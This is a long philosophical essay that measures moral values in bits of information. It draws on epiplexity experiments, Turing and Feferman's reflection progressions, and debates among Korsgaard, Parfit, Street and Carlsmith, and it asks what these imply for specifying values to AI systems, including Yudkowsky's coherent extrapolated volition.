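Finzi and colleagues prove that computation can increase time-bounded entropy. Their theorem concerns pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell apart from coin flips. If the seed has k bits and the output has n, the time-bounded entropy rises by more than

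n − k − nε − c,

where ε is the small advantage that a fast program might have in telling the output from real coin flips, and c is a constant.

If we treat the 200-bit moral rule as a randomly chosen seed and its million verdicts as the output, then with ε at one in a billion the increase is about 999,800 bits, less the constant, while the Shannon entropy remains 200 bits. These figures are only an illustration, because the theorem is about how the quantities grow as seeds become longer. The theorem also assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which nobody has proved, though modern cryptography depends on it.

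But the theorem does not explain AlphaZero. The added bits are unpredictable noise to the observer, and Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of such a generator has almost no epiplexity. For large amounts of epiplexity, they prove only that, under similar assumptions, some data have an epiplexity that grows at least with the logarithm of their length, which they describe as very modest. They conjecture that a program's length sets no fixed limit on the epiplexity of its output, and support this with experiments.

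In one of these, Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata, which consist of a row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a rule determines each cell's new state from its current state and the states of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so a rule takes only eight bits to write down. They filled rows of 64 cells at random and ran a rule for 48 steps, then trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens of data for each rule.

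The results depended heavily on the rule. With rule 15, which produces simple repeating behaviour, the models soon predicted perfectly and there was little to learn. With rule 30 they made no progress, so the data had the maximum time-bounded entropy and no measurable epiplexity. With rule 54 the models kept improving slowly with more computing power, and the data had high epiplexity. Rules 30 and 54 differ in only two of their eight bits and take the same amount of work to run.

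The patterns that the models learned from rule 54 were partly a substitute for computing power. The rule produces recurring shapes that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and an observer who cannot simulate all the steps can predict fairly well by learning how these shapes behave. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that could work out the intermediate rows step by step. With limited computing power, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as it apparently learned more about the shapes. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly, and the measured epiplexity then dropped sharply.

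These measurements are estimates. One method uses the area under a network's training curve to estimate how much the network has learned, which Finzi and colleagues admit is not rigorous. Its figures are typically several times higher than those from their more careful method, although the two methods rank datasets similarly. Both methods search only among neural networks, so a shorter program of another kind could change the totals.

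### Moral rules as shortcuts

The rule 54 experiments suggest how utilitarians could explain why ordinary morality looks complicated. Perhaps the target has a short description, such as the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain, but nobody can calculate the consequences of every act. People with limited time would then need rules about promises, honesty and friendship, much as the models needed to learn about travelling shapes. The list of rules could be long even if the principle behind it was short, and reflection could add useful rules without any new moral input.

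Someone like Ross, who held that there are several basic duties, would answer that the rule against breaking promises isn't a shortcut for applying some other principle. The experiments can't show which view is right. Finzi and colleagues knew the automaton's short rule because they had chosen it, but there is no agreed moral principle to check the list of duties against.

AlphaZero also shows the limits of the comparison. Its programmers gave it the goal, checkmating the opponent, as part of the rules of chess. It then learned a great deal about how to reach that goal. If the programmers had changed one bit so that the checkmated player wins, the same algorithm would have learned equally sophisticated strategies for losing at ordinary chess. More play would not have revealed which version they ought to have chosen.

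Reflection on values can similarly find consequences that a person could not have foreseen, and those consequences may be essential for acting well. But working out consequences cannot answer questions that the starting point leaves open. Suppose the 200-bit rule covers only 999,000 of the million cases. There are 2^1,000 ways to fill in the remaining 1,000, all consistent with the rule. Running the rule for longer cannot supply the missing verdicts, because processing does not add information. A person could adopt a further principle that covers them, but that principle would need a source other than the rule.

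In practice, a person with limited time may be unable to tell questions their values leave open from questions that are only difficult. If they have thought about a problem for twenty years without reaching an answer, their values might imply an answer that takes thirty years to find, or no answer at all. A faster reasoner only partly solves this. If its verdicts seem random to the person, they cannot tell whether it derived a verdict from their values or made it up. The reasoner would also need to give them an argument short enough to check.

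The amount of structure that reflection finds is also a poor measure of how much that structure matters morally. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games recorded with either the moves or the final position first. The format with the final position first had higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from it were much better than the others at judging which side was ahead, but about equally good at solving chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much an observer learns from data, not whether what it learns is relevant to a particular task. Someone could likewise spend years developing an intricate theory of etiquette through reflection that had little to do with right action.

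### Theories that endorse themselves

Logicians have studied a kind of reflection that goes beyond drawing out consequences. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory with a computable list of axioms and enough basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But anyone who accepts the theory presumably thinks it is consistent, and can add that claim as a new axiom. The stronger theory can't prove its own consistency either, so they can repeat the step. In *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, Walsh (2021) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who explored it in 1939.

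If the process begins with Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers, the stages are

T₀ = Peano arithmetic, and Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + "Tₙ is consistent".

After all the finite stages, one can combine their axioms into a single theory, T_ω, and then form T_ω₊₁ by adding the statement that T_ω is consistent. This is somewhat like a person endorsing their own values and then drawing conclusions from that endorsement.

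Each stage proves something the previous one could not, and this gain requires very little information. To generate the millionth theory, a program needs only Peano arithmetic, the instruction for adding consistency statements, and the number one million, which takes at most about 30 bits. The instruction to trust what one already accepts is part of the reflection procedure and does not follow from Peano arithmetic.

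Whether such trust is a good idea depends on the starting point. Adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic produces a consistent theory. But this theory implies its own inconsistency, because any theory that contains an inconsistent theory is also inconsistent. If someone who accepts the theory adds the statement that it is consistent, they get a contradiction. Reflection has then exposed an error, but the contradiction alone isn't enough to determine which statement to give up.

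### Every arithmetical truth, by some path

Turing showed that his process can prove any true statement of the form "every whole number passes this mechanical test." Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, has this form. If it is true, some version of the process proves it at stage ω + 1.

In 1962, Solomon Feferman obtained a much stronger result by adding stronger statements at each stage. For every property that the language of arithmetic can express, these statements assert that any number the theory proves to have the property does have it. Feferman proved that every true statement of arithmetic is provable at some stage of some such process. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives new proofs of this result and determines how many stages are necessary. For statements of the form "for every x there is a y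 such that for every z", a process of length ω + 1 is enough.

This seems to show that reflection can settle everything. Peano arithmetic leaves infinitely many questions open, and no computable list of axioms answers them all correctly. Yet we can apparently derive any of the answers by repeatedly adding to a theory the axiom that it is sound.

The explanation lies in the words "some version". A statement that a theory is consistent has to describe the theory's axioms, usually with a program that lists them. Different programs can list the same axioms, and the choice of program can hide the answer to the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* explains that this can happen even at the first stage. For example, a theory can be described as having all the axioms of Peano arithmetic and, if Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample,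 also the axiom 0 = 1.

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, this is an eccentric description of Peano arithmetic. A counterexample would have added the absurd axiom, so the statement that the theory under this description is consistent implies the conjecture. Anyone who adds that statement to Peano arithmetic can therefore prove the conjecture immediately. But to know that the description refers to Peano arithmetic, they must already know that the conjecture is true.

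Turing's proof uses a similar trick at stage ω, and the consistency statements from all the earlier stages contribute nothing. Turing acknowledged, in a remark Walsh quotes, that "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value" and that the proof in effect assumes what it sets out to prove. Feferman's proof is far more intricate, but the encyclopedia finds the same circularity in it, since recognizing a path that leads to a given truth is at least as hard as recognizing the truth.

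The information in the path is easy to count. A short program can turn any statement of Goldbach's form into a path that proves it, even if the statement is false, in which case the path leads to an inconsistent theory. A mathematician with 1,000 unrelated conjectures of this form can therefore produce 1,000 paths, but must decide which to trust. This takes up to 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, the same ones needed to decide which conjectures to believe.

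Pakhomov and colleagues note that no single path proves every true statement of this form, because each path amounts to a consistent theory with a computable list of axioms, and no such theory proves them all. So a mathematician who fixes the path in advance will always leave some of these true statements unproved.

The strength of the soundness statement also matters. Turing conjectured that a weaker statement would be enough, one that covers single sentences separately instead of all the numbers with a property. Feferman disproved this by showing that, whichever path is chosen, the weaker version proves only what follows from Peano arithmetic together with the true statements of Goldbach's form.

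Allowing only natural descriptions of the axioms might prevent the trick and show how much self-endorsement achieves without it. Walsh considers this an open problem, because nobody has found a precise definition of "natural" that excludes the artificial descriptions.

The same difficulty arises for a person who can choose how to reflect on their values. They might read the arguments for one side first, or give intuitions about particular cases more weight than general principles. If the result depends on such choices, anyone who tries several ways of reflecting and keeps the most appealing conclusion is relying on what they already found appealing.

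## The case that reason alone determines right action

Some philosophers hold that reason alone determines right action, whatever a person already finds appealing. On this view, a sadist, a saint and someone who cares only about stamps would all reach the same conclusions if they reasoned well enough.

If reason alone determines right action, then specifying right action takes almost no bits beyond a description of rational agency and the relevant facts about the world. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, K(T|R,w) is close to zero, where T is the target, R is the description of rational agency and w is the facts.

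The law that reflection only passes on information does not refute this claim, but it does restrict it. Suppose that a procedure f, given the facts, turns every starting point into the target. It must then work for the simplest starting point too, such as wanting only paperclips, so

K(T|w) ≤ K(f) + K(simplest starting point) + constant.

If the reasoning procedure f takes 500 bits to describe and the simplest starting point takes 50, then the target can be described in at most about 550 bits to someone who knows the facts. Such a procedure could not lead everyone to a table of 1,000 unrelated verdicts. So if reasoners converge from every starting point, either the target is short or the description of good reasoning is long.

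A long description of a competent reasoner could make the claim empty. If we define competent reasoners as people who accept the right values, they will converge on those values by definition. Defenders need an account of reason written without the moral answers in mind.

### Korsgaard's argument from agency

Christine Korsgaard tries to derive morality from the fact that people act for reasons. Her view is a form of constructivism, which holds that correct reasoning produces normative truths instead of discovering them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* says such views are appealing because they promise truths that don't depend on our actual judgements but still have authority over us.

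Korsgaard starts from our ability to step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. She imagines a lawyer who finds a rich client's new will. The old will left his money to medical research, but the new one leaves it to a nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. The lawyer would feel guilty about suppressing the new will. But she has read Hume, and she believes she would feel guilty only because injustice usually does harm, which in this case it would not. So she discounts the guilt and decides to do whatever is useful. Then she can ask why usefulness is a reason. Korsgaard looks for something that would end this questioning.

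Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, divides Korsgaard's argument into three phases. In the first, Korsgaard follows Kant in arguing that a free will must act on some law, since it would otherwise have no reasons, but that it can't take its law from outside, since it would then not be free. Kant's categorical imperative, to act only on a principle that one could will to be a law, satisfies both conditions because it only tells the will to choose a law. The imperative therefore rules out very little, since an egoist who always serves their own interests is following a law, and so is someone who makes it a principle to act on the desire of the moment.

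The second phase concerns the value of one's own humanity. Whether someone treats a desire as a reason depends on how they think of themselves, for example as a parent, a doctor or a member of a church. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity. She argues that people need such identities because they are reflective animals who cannot act without reasons. Someone who takes the reasons of a parent seriously must therefore value being the kind of creature that needs reasons. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, she makes the point by saying that when we treat what is good for us as worthy of rational pursuit, we express a value that we necessarily place on ourselves.

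One could object that having to believe in one's own value doesn't make the belief true. Korsgaard replies that we have access to value only from the standpoint of someone making a choice, just as we can't see the colours another person sees by opening their skull. Stern thinks this phase succeeds in one of its forms, if we grant Korsgaard's separate arguments against the view that values exist independently of valuers.

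The third phase extends this value to other people. Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone is not enough, because it only requires me to admit that if my humanity gives me reasons, yours gives you reasons, and we could still be permanently at odds. She draws on Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was impossible in principle to share, because nothing would then count as using a word wrongly. She thinks the same is true of reasons. If you are hurting me and I ask how you would like it if someone did that to you, you can't hear my words as just noise, and understanding them already gives you a reason to stop.

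Critics have found this phase the least convincing. Stern quotes the philosopher John Skorupski's reply that other people can understand an egoist's reasons, and even accept that they have force for the egoist, without adopting them. In that case the egoist's reasons are not private in Wittgenstein's sense. The difference between "value your own humanity" and "value everyone's humanity" takes only a few bits to state, but it separates egoism from morality, so something else has to settle it if the structure of agency doesn't.

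Even if Korsgaard's argument succeeded completely, it would leave much of the target unspecified. She says that she wants to show where obligation comes from, and she postpones the questions of which obligations we have and how to resolve conflicts between them. Someone who knows that every person matters still has to decide whether to break a promise to one person in order to help another. Her argument might determine a few very important bits of the target without making K(T|R,w) small.

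### Parfit's expectation of agreement

Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion from an opposing view of what values are. As a moral realist, he thought there were truths, independent of anyone's attitudes, about what we have reason to do. In *On What Matters*, he claimed that people would have similar beliefs about these truths if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences.

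Parfit's best evidence was his own work on moral theory. Followers of Kant, contractualists (who look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject) and consequentialists (who judge by results) had seemed to disagree deeply, but he argued that the best versions of all three theories support the same principles. He compared the three groups to people climbing one mountain from different sides.

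If he was right, the target may have a fairly short description. But his combined theory refers to the principles that would make things go best, and someone still has to specify what "best" means. Disagreement among philosophers is hard to use as evidence for or against him, because nobody has met all his conditions. When two careful people still disagree, a defender can always suspect that something distorted one person's judgment. To test the claim, we would need a way to identify distortions without relying on which answer a person gives.

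The comparison with mathematics makes the claim easier to believe. Mathematicians from very different cultures agree on what follows from a few axioms, and nobody thinks a person's upbringing determines whether there are infinitely many primes. If ethics has an equally short list of axioms that every reasoner must accept, a very short specification could determine the right action in every possible case.

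People can agree on which theorems follow from which axioms, however, and still disagree about the axioms. In Euclid's geometry, exactly one line through a point not on a given line is parallel to that line, while in hyperbolic geometry there are infinitely many. Both systems are consistent if either is, and mathematicians can study both, but a person deciding whether to keep a promise must either keep it or break it. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane has argued that even if many rival moral systems were true in the way that rival geometries are, we would still have to decide which one to act on.

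### Coherent eccentrics

Hume denied that reason alone determines what we want. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

Sharon Street has developed this view into what she calls Humean constructivism. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that people can assess any of their values, but only by relying on other values they hold. What a person has reason to do then depends on the values they began with, so two people who reason perfectly from different values can have different reasons. People agree as much as they do because they share a nature and live in similar circumstances.

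Street accepts the disturbing consequences. An ideally coherent Caligula, who tortures people for fun and has no other value that conflicts with it, would make no mistake in reasoning and would have conclusive reason to continue. (In later work she allows that one conclusion about reasons follows from every possible practical standpoint, but she does not claim that morality does.)

Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain and pleasure in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains Street's reply that the case is underdescribed. If the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets his choice, his earlier selves are effectively in conflict with his Tuesday self, plotting to make it suffer.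 If he remains indifferent through Tuesday, there is no such conflict.

The phrase "except on Tuesdays" adds perhaps 20 bits to a description of the man's values. Checking the values for consistency won't remove it, because the exception contradicts nothing else he accepts. A rule against arbitrary exceptions would remove it, but would have to specify which exceptions are arbitrary. Most people think it reasonable to care more about their own children than about strangers, while some utilitarians think this is no less arbitrary than caring about days of the week. Parfit could answer that recognising arbitrariness is part of being rational. Street would then ask why anyone who lacked this standard must adopt it.

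David Enoch raised a similar question about Korsgaard's approach in a 2006 paper. Even if agency commits every agent to morality, someone could still ask why they should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", Enoch's name for a creature much like an agent but without the feature that creates the commitment. A shmagent would do things on purpose, or something very close to it, and would have no obligation to be moral.

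Defenders reply that only an agent can ask for a reason, so anyone who asks the question has already accepted the commitments. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give a player reason to care about winning it. Someone forced to play chess could follow the rules without trying for checkmate. If "playing chess" requires trying to win, they are doing something else, and that doesn't seem to be a mistake. The dispute is therefore about whether being unable to avoid doing something gives it authority over us, and I know of no neutral premise that would settle it.

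### What logic proves about "ought" and "is"

Hume also remarked that moral writers slide from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Many philosophers took this to mean that no "ought" follows logically from an "is". In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior showed that this principle, as usually stated, is false.

From "Tea-drinking is common in England" we can validly infer "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot". If the either-or sentence counts as an ought-claim, we have derived an ought-claim from a factual one. If it doesn't, we can combine it with another factual claim, "Tea-drinking is not common in England", and derive that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. (These two premises can both be true, though only if all New Zealanders ought to be shot.) So the principle that no ought-claim follows from factual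 claims alone fails however we classify the either-or sentence.

Later logicians repaired the principle by defining more carefully which sentences it covers. Gillian Russell, at first with Greg Restall, called a sentence descriptive if changing only the norms never turns it from true to false, and normative if, whenever it is true, some change in the norms alone would make it false. Prior's sentence is neither descriptive nor normative by these definitions.

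These definitions allow a short proof. Suppose that some consistent descriptive premises entailed a normative conclusion. Then the conclusion would be true in every situation where the premises are true. But in any such situation, we can change only the norms so that the conclusion becomes false. The premises stay true because they are descriptive, so they don't entail the conclusion.

Gerhard Schurz proved a result that also covers mixed sentences like Prior's. If a conclusion that follows from purely descriptive premises contains an ought-claim, the content of that claim is irrelevant, in the sense that we could replace it with any other content and the inference would remain valid. The fact that tea-drinking is common equally implies that either tea-drinking is common or all New Zealanders ought to receive free cake. Schurz's theorem holds only for logics without bridge principles, which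 are axioms that connect what is with what ought to be. For example, given the bridge principle "ought implies can", the fact that someone can't swim implies that it is not the case that they ought to swim to a drowning child.

These theorems show that deriving right action from facts requires a bridge principle, but they set no minimum length for it. The utilitarian's 65-bit sentence is one such principle. The theorems also leave open whether reason could justify a bridge principle without formally deducing it from facts. They do not refute Korsgaard, because her premises already include claims about what an agent must treat as a reason.

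### Evolution as a source of moral information

If moral truths exist independently of our attitudes, we need to explain how our attitudes came to contain information about them. Street argues that evolution makes this hard to explain. People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite attitudes would have left few descendants. She suggests that if we had evolved like lions, males might feel that circumstances sometimes demand killing another male's young.

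Let M be the moral truths, F the pressures of natural selection and A our attitudes. If M could affect A only through F, then in Shannon's measure

I(A;M) ≤ I(F;M).

So if selection had nothing to do with the moral truths, our attitudes would contain no information about them. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Someone who guessed the answers to 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions would get at least 90 right about once in 65 quadrillion attempts.

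The luck we would need depends on the length of the target. If all moral truths followed from one of 1,000 equally likely principles, evolution would have had a one in 1,000 chance of pushing us toward the right one. A realist who believes in a short target can therefore reject Street's assumption that the range of possible truths is huge, but a one in 1,000 chance is still a poor basis for confidence.

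Realists might hope that reflection could correct our attitudes. Street replies that people judge their attitudes by other attitudes with the same origin. The law about information supports her up to a point, since anything that reflection adds must come from the reflection procedure. But a believer in pure reason holds that the procedure contains the information. Street's reply therefore also needs her claim that our standards of reflection are products of the same history.

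### Realist replies

A realist can claim instead that selection did track the moral truths. Street quotes Parfit's suggestion that just as cheetahs were selected for speed, we were selected for our ability to respond to reasons. She thinks a simpler explanation is better. The feeling that one should return a favour, like the reflex that pulls a hand from a hot surface, links a circumstance to a useful response, so it would have helped our ancestors whether or not it was true. This explains why we have these particular attitudes without needing independent moral truths. Street admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative, though she thinks their outline is secure. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation all fail.

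Enoch, a realist, proposed a common cause. If survival is generally good, then evolution, by pushing us toward attitudes that promote survival, also pushed us toward attitudes that are often correct, even though moral truths never influenced anyone's genes. This would explain the information in our attitudes. But the explanation assumes that survival is good, and evolution would have given us that judgement whether or not it was true. A creature that evolved to value something else could use the same argument to conclude that its own attitudes are often correct.

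Whether this complaint is fair depends on what we can demand of a defence. *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) answers that we can test some of our normative beliefs against others, but that demanding an independent defence of all of them together leads to excessive scepticism. We can't prove that our eyes are reliable without using our senses either. Katzke attributes a related objection to Katia Vavova, who argues that evolutionary debunking works only if it leads to scepticism about everything. The comparison with eyesight helps the realist less than it seems to, because our best theory of vision explains how light carries information from objects to the eye, whereas the realist's theory has to assume some moral truths before it can explain how we know any.

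Other realists think that we can know moral truths by understanding them, without any causal contact. Numbers have no causal effect on anyone's brain, but a person who understands addition can see that two and three make five. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau hold that some moral claims, such as "it is wrong to slaughter people for fun", are true because of the concepts they contain, so anyone who fully grasps those concepts is in a position to know that the claims are true. This would provide some information, but probably only about the clearest cases. A critic can also ask why we should guide our actions by these concepts instead of slightly different ones that Caligula might prefer.

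Moral beliefs also differ from arithmetical ones in how their usefulness can be explained. If an ancestor saw two wolves enter a cave and one leave, it was useful to believe that one was still inside, because that was true. It is harder to explain in the same way why believing in a duty to one's children was useful. *Knowing What Matters (draft)* (2011), a paper in defence of realism, argues that Parfit concedes too much to sceptics who appeal to the causal origins of our beliefs, and that the distinctions he then draws can't make up for it.

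Debunking arguments can also undermine some moral beliefs and spare others, which may favour a short value specification. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone's welfare, which natural selection had little reason to produce. If they are right, much of the long list of things people value is a product of our ancestry, and a short principle survives. But even if evolution didn't produce a belief, it doesn't follow that we hold the belief because it is true.

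### A short target that nobody can recognise

Even if a realist is right and the target follows from one short principle, deriving the target from that principle may take too long. For example, a principle about every consequence of an act would be too slow to compute.

The right principle may also be hard to recognise. If there are 1,000 candidate principles of similar length, we need only about ten more bits to identify the right one. We would normally get those bits by comparing the principles with our judgements about cases. But if Street is right about what realism implies, those judgements contain no information about which principle is true, and even a reasoner with unlimited computing power could have no way to get the missing bits.

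Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider what this means for people who want to give AI systems the right values. They compare our position to that of someone who believes baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that a pill caused the belief. The belief might still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it.

A natural response is to specify values by reference, telling an AI to follow whichever moral theory is true. Dale and Saad point out that choosing this instruction is itself a value judgement. An argument that undermines all our value judgements therefore undermines this one too.

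They also doubt that constructivism avoids the problem. The claim that our attitudes make moral claims true is meant to hold whatever our attitudes are, so evolution may have misled us about that claim as well. A constructivist's reflection procedure might also respond to evolutionary evidence. Suppose someone believes wasting food is always wrong, but would give up the belief after learning how it evolved. On the constructivist's own account, the evolutionary facts are then evidence against the belief.

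Dale and Saad stress that debunking arguments could matter even if they are unsound, because an AI might find them convincing. A system that never encountered them in training could change its values when it encountered them later. Removing the relevant facts from its training data would probably fail, because the premises are scattered across many sources and the system might infer from the gap that someone had hidden something important. Training it to accept only good debunking arguments is also risky, because an AI that learned to reject prejudice against other species as a product of tribal instincts might reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason.

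Some favour a parliamentary approach, in which several moral views share influence over what an AI does. This makes it less important to identify the one true principle. But someone has to choose which views get seats and how many votes each has, and those choices become part of the value specification.

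## Whether reflection from one starting point has one end point

People who begin with different values may never converge, but one person's values might still lead to a single result. Many proposals for idealised reflection need something close to this. Suppose an AI is instructed to value whatever Ann would value after ideal reflection. This instruction determines a ranking only if she would reach one set of values. If her reflection could end in any of N equally acceptable sets of values, specifying one takes up to log₂ N further bits, which her starting point did not contain.

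### Eight end points and three missing bits

Suppose Ann considers three pairs of moral principles, and the two principles in each pair contradict each other. For example, one might require her to keep every promise, and the other to break a promise whenever that would do more good. She takes the principles one at a time and adopts each one that fits those she already holds, so she adopts whichever member of a pair comes up first and rejects the other. She always ends up with three principles, one from each pair, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible results, all of them consistent.

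The order in which she considers the six principles determines her result. There are 720 possible orders, and specifying one takes about 9.5 bits. But 90 orders lead to each result, so only three of those bits affect which one she reaches. If we tell her to go through the principles alphabetically, her reflection has a single end point, but only because that instruction fixes the three choices for her.

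Fewer bits are needed on average if Ann's situation makes some orders more likely than others. If her upbringing gives one member of each pair a 90% chance of coming up first, each pair has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the average falls from three bits to about 1.4.

Even a few missing bits can affect many decisions. Suppose Ann may face 1,000 kinds of situation, and each pair of principles disagrees about a different 100 of them. All eight results then agree on 700 of these kinds, and the three bits determine the answer for the other 300. Yudkowsky similarly observes that someone's uncertainty about what kind of person to become may affect hundreds or millions of their other decisions.

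A different procedure could make the order matter less. Suppose a principle of strict honesty conflicts with two other principles, which are compatible with each other. When Ann considers the three one at a time, she keeps only honesty if it comes first, and the other two if it doesn't. If she instead considers all three together and keeps as many as she can, she always keeps the other two. But this rule treats all principles as equally important, and someone who cared most about honesty would prefer another rule. It also doesn't help with the three conflicting pairs, because all eight results contain the same number of principles.

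### Choosing an idealised self

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined these problems for a view he calls idealising subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would have a certain attitude towards it after some process of idealisation, such as learning all the relevant facts. The "because" distinguishes this view from moral realism, as realists would say that ideal reasoners discover values that exist anyway.

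The view appeals to people who reject independent moral truths but think we can be mistaken about what to value. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a man wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a simple robot with no feelings. Learning that one fact would be enough to make him stop caring.

Another of Carlsmith's characters, Giovanni, has a harder problem. He thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He can become consistent by giving up any one of the three beliefs, so without further information there are three end points, and choosing between them takes up to 1.6 bits. Carlsmith stipulates that Giovanni would give up the third belief if he had to choose, so the missing information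 was already in Giovanni's dispositions. Real people may not have such a settled disposition, and what they give up might depend on which case they thought about first.

Someone with full information would also be very unlike any human being. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that bounce between tiny machines. This being says the patterns are a little like happiness, though they are not conscious, and warns that creating a field of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced this being, but his agreement wouldn't show whether the process had given him insight or merely replaced his values with alien ones.

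The same doubt arises in more ordinary cases. Suppose a novel reliably turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no false statements or errors in logic. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard it as brainwashing, while anyone who has read it will think it revealed something important. Idealising subjectivists can't settle the disagreement by asking who is right about the true values, because they hold that the correct process of idealisation determines which values are true.

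One could look for a process of reflection that is best whatever the person's own attitudes are. Giving the person full information is an obvious candidate, but facts alone don't determine how to weigh simple principles against intuitions about cases. Nor do they determine the voting rules if the process is a long debate among many copies of the person.

Using the process that the person already endorses would respect their own standards. However, people can be as conflicted about how to reflect as they are about anything else, and their choice of method might depend on something as trivial as the weather. This approach also puts their opinions about reflection above all their other values, so if their preferred method would make them give up something they cherish, they could not treat that as evidence against the method.

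If we use the process a person would endorse after idealisation, we first have to specify which idealisation. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting procedure by a vote that uses the best voting procedure. Requiring that a process lead the person to endorse that same process is too weak a test, because brainwashing that made someone want only paperclips could also make them grateful for the brainwashing.

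The self-endorsement test would supply some information if many procedures failed it. Suppose there are 16 candidate procedures, each with a different result, so that choosing one takes four bits. If 12 of them would lead the person to reject the procedure they had just used, four remain, and choosing among those takes only two bits. If the person would approve of all 16, the choice still takes four bits.

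The person could also keep adding checks. If they plan to have ten copies of themselves think for a thousand years, they might wonder whether a hundred copies would catch more mistakes, or whether a second group should review the first group's reasoning. Carlsmith says this feels like a game of naming the largest number. Any usable procedure has to stop adding checks at some point, so it also needs a rule for when to stop.

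Carlsmith concludes that a person still has choices to make, both during reflection and at its end. Idealised selves can advise, but the person may decide which of them to trust. Someone who learned that their ideal self would be a villain could reject that self and the parts of their character that led to it. Carlsmith thinks such a choice partly creates the person's values, though he admits he has no complete account of how it differs from picking arbitrarily.

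A choice of this kind adds new information. It can complete an incomplete set of values, but unless it contains information about an independent right answer, it can lead to that answer only by luck.

### Regular and chaotic reflection

Some kinds of reasoning reach the same conclusion whatever order the considerations come in. Suppose two theories start out equally probable, and three independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds in favour of the first theory by 4, by 3 and by 1/2. The final odds are 6 to 1 in any order. In discussions of AI, some people call reflection on values "regular" if it converges on a stable answer that doesn't depend on the order of the considerations.

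They call reflection chaotic when an agent has learned many separate rules, including rules about how to revise rules, and tries to make them coherent. Each revision can change the standard for the next, so the order of revisions can have a lasting effect. An agent's reflection might start out chaotic and become regular later. Ann could choose haphazardly within each of her three pairs of principles and then reason flawlessly from the result. Her later reasoning would be stable, but it would not make the eight possible results converge. An agent that knew it had reached its values this way might also wonder why it should stay committed to them.

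AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that any procedure for reflecting on values is canonical. He sees the benefit of learning facts that help people get what they want and of comparing two possible outcomes in detail. He is more sceptical of open-ended reflection on questions such as whether we really value happiness. People often say they would accept the result of any process that didn't deceive them or have a hidden purpose, but Barnett thinks this condition doesn't pick out a natural class of processes. He expects someone will eventually have to make an arbitrary decision.

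One reply to Barnett is that reading, experience and conversation sometimes lead people to insights they would not otherwise have had. This gives people a reason to reflect, but it doesn't answer his objection, because two different courses of reading could each give the same person insights and still leave them with different values.

### Acting where the possible results agree

An AI acting for people may not need to know exactly where their reflection would end. In his plan for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky introduces three measures of how much the AI should trust a prediction of what someone would want. He calls them ad hoc and expects better ones to replace them.

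Spread is how unsettled the prediction is. For example, there might be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on random events or on facts the AI doesn't know. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want a banana once you had one but would complain if you didn't get one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to you as you are now. At a short distance you would readily agree, at a medium distance you would need a long education first, and at a long distance you would find the wish incomprehensible.

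Yudkowsky wants the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and have little spread or muddle. He wants it to require more agreement before steering the world towards a specific outcome than before preventing one. In his example, there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the predictions are too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess.

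Under a strict version of this rule, an AI acting for Ann would follow the 700 verdicts that all eight of her possible results share, and would need none of the three missing bits. However, it would have no ranking for the other 300 kinds of situation. Sometimes it can wait, but a patient who needs a drug today either gets it or doesn't. A rule of doing nothing when the results disagree will therefore favour inaction in some of these cases, and that preference is part of the specification.

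Yudkowsky's definition of spread includes predictions that are too hard to compute, so spread can be large even when no information is missing. An AI may therefore be no better than a person with limited time at telling open questions from difficult ones.

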